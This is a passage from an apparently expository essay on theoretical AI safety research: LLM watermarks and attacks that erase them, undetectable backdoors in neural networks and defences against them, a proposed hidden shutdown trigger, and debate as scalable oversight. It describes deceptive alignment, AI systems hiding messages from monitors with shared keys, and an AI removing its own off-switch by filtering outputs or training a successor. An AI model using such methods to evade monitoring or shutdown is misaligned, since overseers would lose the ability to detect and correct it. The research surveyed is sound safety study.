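| Four equally likely | About 2.08 | About 42 |
| Ten equally likely | About 2.93 | About 14 |

So detection depends on entropy, which measures how much real choice the model has. *Robust Detection of Watermarks* also proves that the average excess over ordinary text is between 0.64 and 1 times the entropy, measured with natural logarithms. In practice, there is often enough entropy. Aaronson reported in 2022 that Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype, and that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

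The signal also survives light editing. Suppose r depends on a token and the four before it. Replacing a one-token word then changes five scores. Ten scattered replacements in the 200-token example would change 50 scores, whose average would fall to 1. The other 150 would still average 1.5, so the total would be about 275, which is still more than five standard deviations above ordinary text. But if someone has another AI system reword the whole text, few of the original sequences remain, and Aaronson conceded that his scheme can't detect that.

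### Undetectable watermarks

A subtler flaw in Aaronson's scheme is that the pseudorandom function gives the same numbers whenever the same few tokens recur. A user who sent the same prompt many times might notice that the model always continued a certain phrase in the same way. Giving the function a longer stretch of preceding text makes repeats rarer, but each edit then spoils more scores.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set out to remove this flaw. They define an undetectable watermark with the distinguisher game that cryptographers use for pseudorandom functions. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send any prompts and choose new ones based on earlier answers. They also require that the detector recognise any output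 that involved enough randomness, and that text written without the key have only a negligible chance of triggering it. The last requirement matters because schools had already used classifiers to accuse innocent students, and false accusations fell more often on people who weren't native speakers of English.

The definition also let Christ, Gunn and Zamir guarantee that the watermark does no noticeable harm to the writing without defining good writing, which is very hard to do. As *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* (2024), a survey of the field, points out, any efficient test that rated watermarked text as worse would also tell the two models apart, so the watermark wouldn't be undetectable.

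Their simplest scheme solves the problem on paper but is very inefficient to run. The model writes a whole response, and the software feeds it into a pseudorandom function that returns a string of, for example, 20 bits. If the bits aren't all zeros, the software discards the response and has the model write another. The detector checks whether a text produces all zeros. An ordinary text passes this check about once in a million times, so the model has to write about a million responses to produce one that passes.

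Their main scheme is efficient. The model begins each response with genuinely random choices, and the software tracks how much randomness they contain. Once the opening is almost certainly unique, the software uses it as an extra input to the pseudorandom function for the rest of the response. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possibility. Two responses share pseudorandom numbers only if they have the same opening. If each opening contains 128 bits of randomness, the chance that a new response repeats the opening of any of a billion earlier ones is less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

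The guarantee requires a lot of text, though. The proof uses a single security parameter, λ, for several purposes, and the detector flags a text only when a score is λ standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. For simplicity, the scheme treats text as binary digits, about 17 for each GPT-4 token. If λ is 128 and every digit is a fair coin toss, a text needs about 34,000 digits to be flagged. An engineer could choose a much lower cutoff, but that would weaken the guarantee against false accusations. Christ and colleagues list the amount of entropy their scheme needs as an open problem.

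They also prove that some limits apply to every undetectable watermark. One is that it can't mark text that contains too little randomness, even if the model's outputs contain plenty on average. For example, if a model answers "no" 99% of the time and otherwise writes a very long random essay, the average randomness is high, but 99% of the outputs can't be watermarked.

Users with a fairly strong form of access to the model can also remove any undetectable watermark. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, the method described in the proof would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from 48 cents to about $960. That would put off most students, but because the method exists, nobody can prove such a watermark safe against everyone.

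### Codes that survive editing

To make a watermark both undetectable and robust, Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, combined error correction with pseudorandomness, two properties that seem to conflict. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. In the simplest code, the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. But this leaves an obvious pattern, such as 000111000, whereas a pseudorandom string has no pattern that an efficient algorithm can find. Christ and Gunn constructed codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key, but which the key holder can still decode after damage.

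The software gives the model a fresh codeword for each response, in place of the random numbers it would otherwise use. Each bit of the text then tends to match the corresponding bit of the codeword, so the text is a copy of the codeword with some errors. Editing the text adds more errors, and the decoder corrects for both kinds. Because every response has a new codeword, repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the watermark.

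If the text is long enough, this works even after someone randomly replaces any fixed percentage of the bits below 50%, or deletes any fixed percentage below 100%. The proof depends on assumptions about problems such as learning parity with noise, which involves working out a hidden string of bits from many equations about it, some of them wrong.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) argues that such codes are also necessary, in a formal sense, for watermarks that are both robust and undetectable. This is real progress of the kind UK AISI hopes theory will produce. Theorists had turned the goal of making a watermark that nobody notices and that is hard to erase into a question about codes, which they could improve step by step.

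The word "randomly" limits the guarantee, because people don't edit text at random. In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Golowich and Moitra handled a fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions together. But their codes use a large alphabet, so the text has to contain much more randomness. In 2025, Christ, Gunn, Golowich, Moitra and Wichs achieved the same robustness with a binary alphabet, but under a less standard assumption and only for codes in which the encoder also needs the secret key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026), which describes this sequence of results, allows a public encoder and an alphabet of fixed size. It still calls the theory of these codes "far from satisfactory".

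All of these results measure damage by the number of changed symbols. That works well for typing errors but poorly for paraphrases, which can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning, and for translations, which replace all of them. In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson asked whether a watermark could be embedded in the underlying ideas, so that it would survive both. He didn't know the answer or how to state the question formally.

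Some 2026 work moves in this direction for images. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) formally defines watermarks for models that the designer can run but not look inside, with a detector that examines images. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) applies pseudorandom codes to image generators. Neither definition covers what it means for two essays to contain the same ideas.

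### The impossibility theorem

Barak and his co-authors asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined opponent. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about the attacker:

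- The attacker can judge quality, which means being able to tell whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the watermarked one.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes could lead to almost any good answer.

The theorem covers every watermark, including ones with a secret key. The attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the company uses or have a model as powerful as the one that wrote the text.

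The result follows largely from the need to avoid false accusations. A detector that rarely flags innocent text can flag only a small fraction of the good answers to a prompt. Most good answers therefore carry no watermark, and an attacker who can move freely among good answers will usually end up at an unwatermarked one. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original text. For example, a student who wants to cheat can use any essay that would get the same grade.

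This limits what Aaronson's idea-level watermark could achieve. It might survive translation and paraphrase, which keep the ideas, but it couldn't stop someone willing to accept different ideas from removing it. It would be a weak watermark in the theorem's terms, though much more useful than today's watermarks.

The first assumption is fairly easy to believe, because checking an essay is usually no harder than writing one, and an attacker can ask a language model to do the checking. The second is more doubtful. It fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, although such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark either. The harder cases are prompts that have many good answers but where small changes tend to spoil an answer, as they might in a long computer program. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for some prompts, and argue that it will usually hold where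 watermarking is possible.

They also tested the theorem's prediction on three published text watermarks, using a small open model, Llama 2 7B, to complete news articles. Before the attack, the average watermark scores were between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above those of ordinary text. Afterwards they were between 0.7 and 1.6, too low for a standard statistical test to flag. GPT-4 compared the new texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, and its average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09, which suggests that the attack slightly reduced quality. The tests covered only one small model and one kind of writing, so they don't show that the attack works as well on a long technical report.

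The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict the one about pseudorandom codes, because the two assume different opponents. Christ and Gunn's opponent damages a limited share of the text at random, while Zhang and colleagues' opponent may change anything as long as the result is good. A school or government that wants to catch deliberate deception has to worry about the second opponent. The specification gap here is the difference between the two opponents, and the impossibility theorem shows that, under its assumptions, no code can eliminate it completely.

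Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because better models are better judges of quality. Watermarks would then become easier to defeat as AI becomes more capable. This is a problem for optimists, because the concern about extinction is about very capable AI.

Weak watermarks are still worth having. Many cheats are lazy and just copy and paste a model's output, which even a weak watermark would catch. Watermarks would also help companies keep machine-written text out of the data they train new models on.

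### From prototype to product

In 2022, Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. When he spoke to Filan a few months later, the company was "still weighing the pros and cons". Christ and Gunn mention that several companies, including OpenAI and Google, had pledged to watermark their models' output, but OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method.

The company's fear of losing customers made commercial sense. Customers who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to switch to a rival without a watermark, and the others gain little by staying. Watermarks most benefit teachers and readers, who don't pay for the text. If every company adopted watermarks together, customers couldn't avoid them by switching, but a company that adopts them first risks losing customers to the rest.

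Better mathematics wouldn't have helped much with this, because some customers don't want anyone to be able to identify the writing as AI-generated, and the purpose of a watermark is to make that possible. The theorems about quality only address the worry that a watermark will make the writing worse.

Google did deploy a watermark. Google DeepMind's Gemini models use a method that Aaronson considers very close to his own, as part of a system called SynthID. This is good evidence that the method can work in a real product and that a large company can accept the commercial risk. But in late 2025 people had to apply to use the detector, and Aaronson complained that Google had been stingy with access. His fellow professors had been begging him for a way to check their students' essays, and SynthID was of limited use to them.

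Whatever Google's reasons were, access to the detector poses a dilemma. Teachers can only use a watermark if they can run the detector, but a student who can run it can keep editing an essay until the detector no longer flags it. Restricting access protects against this, but it also shuts out most of the people who would want to use the watermark.

Even if every leading company used watermarks, people could turn to other models. Aaronson told Filan that if only three companies had state-of-the-art models, persuading those three would be enough, but only temporarily. Even if everyone else stayed three or four years behind, he expected that by 2027 people could run models as good as the best of 2023 or 2024 on their own computers. Those models wouldn't be the best available, but they would be good enough to write a term paper, and someone who controls the software that picks the tokens can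 leave the watermark out.

Watermarking gives mixed support to premise 3 of the optimistic inference, which assumes that companies will use the solutions theorists find. One company used the method and another didn't, although its own researcher had invented it and a colleague had built it. Watermarking was also easy to adopt, because it required no retraining and made no noticeable difference to the writing. A safety measure that made models slower or less capable would presumably meet more resistance.

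### Whether a watermark bears on extinction risk

Colleagues in alignment sometimes tell Aaronson that they care more about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity than about stopping undergraduates from cheating. He answers that watermarking is one case of a much broader question, which is whether anyone can mark an AI so that people will always recognise its output.

A good watermark could help with some serious dangers. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that most of the misuses he could think of required people to conceal GPT's involvement. If someone used a model to impersonate officials during a crisis, for example, a watermark could reveal that a model wrote the messages. It might even identify the account behind them, since *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the undetectable scheme so that a response can carry any hidden message.

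The same technique could also make things worse. Two AI systems that shared a key could in principle use it to pass messages that the people monitoring them couldn't distinguish from ordinary text.

The present schemes offer very little protection in the scenario that frightens Aaronson's colleagues most. Aaronson liked his design because it wraps around the neural network without going inside it, which made it possible to prove things about the scheme. But the watermark is therefore part of the company's software and not part of the AI, so an AI that copied its network to another computer could write without the wrapper. An AI that stayed where it was could still do a great deal of harm with perfectly watermarked text, because a watermark shows where a message came from and not what the AI is trying to achieve.

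Watermarking was also an unusually convenient problem for theorists. Christ, Gunn and Zamir didn't have to define good writing, because they could compare the watermarked model with the original and only had to prove that nobody could tell their outputs apart. Researchers can't take this shortcut with the central difficulty, because they have no known example of an AI with good goals to use for comparison. The success with watermarks is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, the step from the solved problems to AI safety as a whole.

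If an AI controlled its own software, only a mark inside the network itself could last. Theorists have applied the same idea of undetectability to behaviour hidden in a network's weights, and Aaronson hoped to use it for an off-switch.

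## Hidden backdoors in neural networks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last few digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell approvals to people the bank ought to refuse.

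Tests on ordinary applications won't expose the backdoor, because the alteration that triggers it almost never occurs by chance. Some researchers had developed other ways to find backdoors, but others kept designing backdoors that those methods missed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model, a backdoor can evade every efficient detector, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

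### What the detector can see

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find it by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find it even with the training data and every weight in the network. The bank in the example has the whole model, so it would want protection against the white-box kind.

Black-box backdoors are possible in any classifier. They use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing many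 doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But someone who inspects the code might notice the checker.

Goldwasser and colleagues could show white-box undetectability only for two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. In one type, each hidden unit uses its random weights to compute a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a random offset and takes the cosine. Training sets only how much each unit counts towards a final total, whose sign gives the network's answer.

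A dishonest trainer draws weights that look random but secretly line up with a key. Adding the key to any input shifts the sum inside every unit by about a half, plus some whole number. This reverses the sign of every cosine, because

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt).

For example, a unit with t = 0.1 outputs about 0.81, and shifting t to 0.6 changes its output to about −0.81. When every unit's output changes sign, the total does too, which changes the decision from "refuse" to "approve".

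To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish the lined-up weights from random ones. This is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) whose difficulty cryptographers rely on to resist quantum computers. The other type of network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. Its backdoor is undetectable if the planted clique problem is hard. In that problem, someone has hidden a large group of mutual acquaintances in a random network of acquaintances, and the task is to find the group.

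In both cases, the trainer cheats only when drawing random numbers. The company could therefore give the bank valid proof that it ran the agreed training method on the agreed data, and still deliver a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would also have to control or verify the random numbers.

These networks are much simpler than a modern language model, in which training adjusts many layers of weights. As of 2022, nobody had shown that the white-box backdoors would survive further training. Backdoors based on signatures can survive it, because Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to rebuild any network, adding one layer, so that the standard training procedure leaves its weights unchanged.

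### A key that gives no advantage

In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson said that Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out "technical issues" with the 2022 paper, but he didn't explain them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a flaw in the paper and credits Christ and Gunn with finding it. This flaw is probably at least part of what Aaronson meant.

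The flaw concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Many models have them even without a backdoor. The 2022 paper didn't analyse how well someone without the key could find them. In the cosine network, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but the key is worthless because a loan applicant could fool the classifier without buying it.

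This is another specification gap. Goldwasser and colleagues required the backdoor to work and stay hidden, but their white-box definition didn't require the key to give its holder an advantage over everyone else. The signature construction doesn't have this problem, since nobody can trigger its backdoor without the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues close the gap with a different kind of backdoor, which makes the network give almost the same output for two different inputs. They assume that the first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress the input. Suppose one unit has the weights 0.83, −1.27 and 0.45. If someone raises all three inputs by 1, the unit's sum changes by only 0.01, because the weights nearly cancel. The backdoor key is a list of whole numbers whose weighted sum is close to zero in every unit of the first layer. The trainer can add this list to any input and barely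 change the output. Anyone could find such a list for three weights, but finding one for a large layer is as hard as solving the lattice problems.

Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such lists, although nobody can find them efficiently. A detector with unlimited computing power could find a list by trying every possibility, but it couldn't be confident that anyone had planted it. Its advantage in telling backdoored networks from honest ones is at most around √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers. With a million inputs and 100 numbers, this limit is about 0.01.

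The construction covers deep networks, which the white-box proofs of 2022 didn't. But it works only if the first layer isn't trained and the later layers don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a 2024 construction that covers some language models. It relies on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits.

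### A game between attacker and defender

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It might be enough to notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task with a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function from an agreed class, and decides how likely each input is.
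2. A random draw from those inputs fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the honest function on the trigger, but may differ from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the honest function with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

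Detecting a backdoor can be impossible if the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the honest function. Suppose each function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. The attacker could choose an honest function that answers yes only to the trigger, and a backdoored one that answers yes only to some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function that answers yes to one random input, and an unrelated input to which it answers no, so she could do no better than guess.

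With the order fixed, the defender's chances depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "approve every loan below a certain amount" has a VC dimension of 1. Some of these rules approve a given loan and others refuse it, but none approves the larger of two loans and refuses the smaller.

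Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the attacker can take 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, make them equally likely, and flip the answer on one of them. The new pattern differs on only one input in 1,000 and is as normal as the old one.

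Suppose the backdoor can change the function's output on only one input in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs, which will probably include none of the changed ones. She learns a rule from the outputs and uses it to predict the correct output on the input in question. She repeats this many times, and if the function's output differs from most of her predictions, she concludes that the input is a trigger. The bound in the proof implies that she wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

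A secret password would meet the condition on ε easily, because it would almost never turn up by chance. The obstacle is computing time, since the general method takes exponentially long. The picture for efficient defenders is more mixed:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples | Yes, if ε is small enough |
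| Decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Circuits of moderate size with few layers | Unknown |
| All circuits of moderate size | No, if one-way functions and secure program scrambling exist |

The defence for decision trees requires no learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. To change the answer for very few inputs, the attacker needs a branch that very few inputs reach, and reaching such a branch takes a long series of tests. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a billion chance of going through 40 or more tests. The defender can therefore reject any input that goes through an unusually large number of tests.

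The negative result for circuits matters more for AI, since circuits of moderate size can carry out any computation that finishes in a reasonable time. The attacker starts with a scrambled pseudorandom function and replaces it with a scrambled copy that gives the opposite answer on the trigger. The correct answers already look random, so a defender who can't unscramble the code can't tell that the answer on the trigger is wrong, even when she is shown that input.

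### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) clean a model without checking whether it has a backdoor. They borrow an analogy from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. People can't see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on self-correction, a technique from the 1980s for getting right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. Suppose that the correct output for any input x between 0 and 100 is 3x + 2, and that a supplier's model gets this right for almost every input. For x = 10 the answer should be 32, but the supplier has made the model output 500. A user can find the answer for 10 without running the model on 10. She runs it on two random inputs, say 40 and 70, and gets 122 and 212. The output rises by 90 when the input rises by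 30, so she works back 30 from 40 to 10 and gets 122 − 90 = 32.

If one of her random inputs is corrupted, her answer will be wrong. She therefore repeats the procedure with new pairs and takes the median. If the supplier has corrupted 1% of inputs, each pair has at most about a 2% chance of including a corrupted input. The median of 15 attempts is wrong only if at least eight attempts are wrong, which has a chance of less than one in a billion.

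Real inputs consist of many numbers, so the user chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with the input she cares about. The difficult part of the proof is choosing them so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. The supplier then can't arrange for bad answers at the points she will use. The 2022 paper had also suggested defending against backdoors by averaging the model's answers over inputs close to the one in question. But a supplier who knows how far from that input the user will go can corrupt the answers to every input within that distance.

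The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, but she does have to assume that the model is accurate on average and that the correct answers lie close to a straight-line rule. She can check the model's average accuracy on a modest random sample, but she has to know in advance that the answers are close to a straight-line rule. If they are, she has little need for a neural network.

Small errors also grow. If the model had answered 123 and 211 in the example, each off by 1, she would have got 35 instead of 32. With n numbers in each input, the basic method can multiply errors by about n. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to curved rules given by polynomials, but for polynomials of degree 3 in 100 variables, their bound lets errors grow by a factor of more than 100 trillion. They also prove that no method could avoid this general kind of growth in a closely related setting.

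They also have a separate method that produces an entire clean model, but the method works only for some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. They call all of this preliminary evidence, and say that a central task for the future is to find realistic kinds of data that suit the technique.

### Planted triggers and deceptive AI

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment. In this analogy, the honest function is a fully cooperative AI, and the backdoored function is one that cooperates only while it detects signs that it is in training. The trigger is an input without those signs. Both the backdoored classifier and the deceptive AI pass every ordinary test, so we can learn little about either by testing its typical behaviour.

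But a deceptive AI's deception comes from training, not from someone planting it, which undermines the game's rule that the trigger must be random. The defender's method exploits the fact that the attacker has to work with whatever trigger is drawn. An AI's bad behaviour might instead depend on a condition closely tied to what it learned, such as having access to a server that nobody monitors. The AI might also recognise such opportunities in many forms, rather than respond to a single password.

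The learning-based defences look especially doubtful here. They train a new function on the suspect one's answers, on the assumption that the new one will be more normal. If ordinary training made the original AI deceptive, training another on its answers could make that one deceptive too. Christiano and colleagues recognise this problem and have more hope for defences that examine how a network reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does, though they have few examples so far.

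Removing a backdoor without detecting it is also hard to extend to deceptive AI. A deceptive AI would meet the requirement of average accuracy, because it behaves well nearly all the time. But the user would also need to know that the right response to every request follows some simple formula, so that she could work it out from responses to unrelated requests, and nobody knows of such a formula for good behaviour.

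In other ways, a deceptive AI might be easier to catch than a planted backdoor. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as deliberate as cryptographic scrambling, although the resulting network could still be very hard for people to read. Developers also have the full training record. In the circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily spot the trigger, and the training record might help in a similar way.

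A planted backdoor can also work perfectly from the day someone installs it, whereas an AI may have to learn to deceive. If that skill develops gradually, as Aaronson told Filan he expected, developers should get some warning. The theorems about backdoors don't account for this.

### A hidden off-switch

Aaronson suggested in his 2025 talk that developers could also use backdoors for safety. They could train a model to shut itself off when it receives a secret instruction, such as ROSEBUD456, and send that instruction if the AI ever started killing people. Cryptography would hide the backdoor in the weights so well that even the model, examining itself, would need an astronomical amount of time to find it.

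Each existing construction lacks something a hidden shutdown command would need. A command based on signatures would be impossible to forge, so a prankster or rival couldn't use it, but an AI that could read its own code might find the signature checker and delete it. The cosine backdoor is hidden from anyone who reads the weights, but outsiders don't need its key to change the network's answers. Using it once also reveals the key to anyone who has both the original and the altered input, since they can subtract one from the other. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could produce a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and whose key stays secret after use.

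Aaronson himself objected that an AI could get rid of a backdoor without finding it. It might surround itself with a program that checks everything it produces and overwrites anything that looks like a shutdown command. Or it could train a second AI with the same goals but without the hidden instruction. He asked how to define a backdoor that a model can't remove, or can remove only by weakening its abilities more than it would accept. He offered no definition, so this formal subproblem isn't yet precise enough to solve.

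The negative result about circuits implies that an AI might be unable to recognise the shutdown instruction when it arrives. This doesn't make the off-switch reliable, because Aaronson's wrapper only has to detect that the AI is about to shut itself off. A method that could remove backdoors from realistic models without detecting them would weaken the off-switch further. It would remove a developer's off-switch as readily as a criminal's backdoor, and an AI could use it on itself.

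### Hiding, cleaning and the size of the risk

The theorems about hiding backdoors are compatible with those about removing them, because removal depends on the structure of the task, while hiding depends on how the network is built and how much computing power the detector has. If the correct answers in a task follow a linear rule, a user can remove even a backdoor that nobody could ever detect. Nobody has shown that the work people want from a highly capable AI has the structure that removal requires.

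The hiding results are a reason for somewhat more concern about human misuse. An organisation that gets a model from a supplier it doesn't trust can't assume that a good enough inspection will reveal a backdoor, even if it has all the weights. The white-box proofs don't cover today's language models as companies train them, but if the hardness assumptions hold, they rule out any inspection method that works efficiently on every network. An insider at an AI company could exploit the same weakness. The company would do better to control the training process, including the random numbers, than to rely on checking the finished model.

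The results provide much less evidence about the risk that an AI turns against people on its own. The hiding theorems show that a skilled attacker can build a network with a hidden backdoor, but not how often ordinary training would produce one, so they give someone who thought deceptive alignment unlikely little reason to think it likely. The cleaning theorems don't offer much reassurance to someone who already thought it likely, because they apply only when people know what form the right answers take.

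Backdoors show why counting solved problems can mislead in premise 2 of the optimistic inference, the step from the solved problems to AI safety as a whole. Theorists have stated the problems of backdoors precisely and solved several on paper, but some of the solutions are proofs that a defender can't win. Such a proof improves researchers' understanding and gives them a reason to stop looking for a universal detector and work on something else, but it doesn't make AI safer until someone finds a defence that works.

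## Debate as a way for a weak judge to check a strong system

Companies train language models partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for those rated highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a program too long for anyone to review, it may be rewarded for work that only looks good. Alignment researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a model whose work people can't reliably judge. This problem is closer to the pessimists' main worry than watermarks or backdoors are, because it concerns what a model learns to do.

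One proposed solution is to have a second AI look for flaws and argue with the first one in front of a human judge. Aaronson recalls that this idea excited the OpenAI alignment team most when it recruited him in 2022. The team hoped that theorems such as IP = PSPACE could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI players. Both see a question and give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Both players may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

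To see how much such a game could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and assumed that both players always make the best possible move. Suppose Alice makes one statement x about a question q, and Bob makes one reply y. Alice can win only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Complexity theorists already knew that any question in PSPACE, the class in the IP = PSPACE theorem, can take this form if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Alice has a winning move at every turn if the statement is true, and Bob does if it's false. A fast judge who sees only one line of argument can therefore settle any question in PSPACE. In the board game Hex, for example, the players can settle who should win from a given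 position by playing the game out, and the judge only has to know the rules.

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims that there are seven:

1. Alice has to split her total between two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second number is false and challenges it.
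2. She says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the two.
3. She says there is one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the range from 15 to 16.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob challenges 15.
5. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

At each step, Alice's two numbers have to add up to the number that Bob challenged, so if that number was false, at least one of the new ones is too. The judge only has to check four additions and test one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about all the primes up to a million takes about 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, she could have given a true answer every time, and Bob would have had no false number to challenge.

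The players have much more work, because Bob has to know the correct count for each range. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10<sup>45</sup> steps. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the players' computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and didn't expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

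They also doubted whether people could serve as the judge. People, unlike an algorithm, tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. A debate about a long mathematical proof might also come down to one small inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge could perhaps check the logic without understanding the terms, but a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

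### Flaws that neither side can find

The 2018 theorem also leaves out a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, after it came up in debates between people. A dishonest player can give what they called an obfuscated argument, which both players know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with another example about primes. Suppose x is a 600-digit number, the product of two random 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice splits that range into ten more,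 so he would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever the argument gets too complicated. If x were prime, an honest Alice could make the same statements, and Bob would find no mistake because there was none. The judge would see the same debate whether or not x was prime. In this example, she could run the quick test herself, but for many questions about research or software, no such test exists.

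With unlimited computing power, Bob would factor x and win. The 2018 theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't cover debates between real AI systems.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) solved this problem for a narrower set of questions. In the simplest version of their protocol, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't use the trick with the factors, because she would have to write a separate step for each possible factor, and there are astronomically many.

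If the argument has T steps, the honest player needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The honest player wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This version uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question a separate copy of a player that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and this makes it harder for a dishonest player to stay consistent.

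People often judge the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because its methods are flawed. She has to state what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, for example three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

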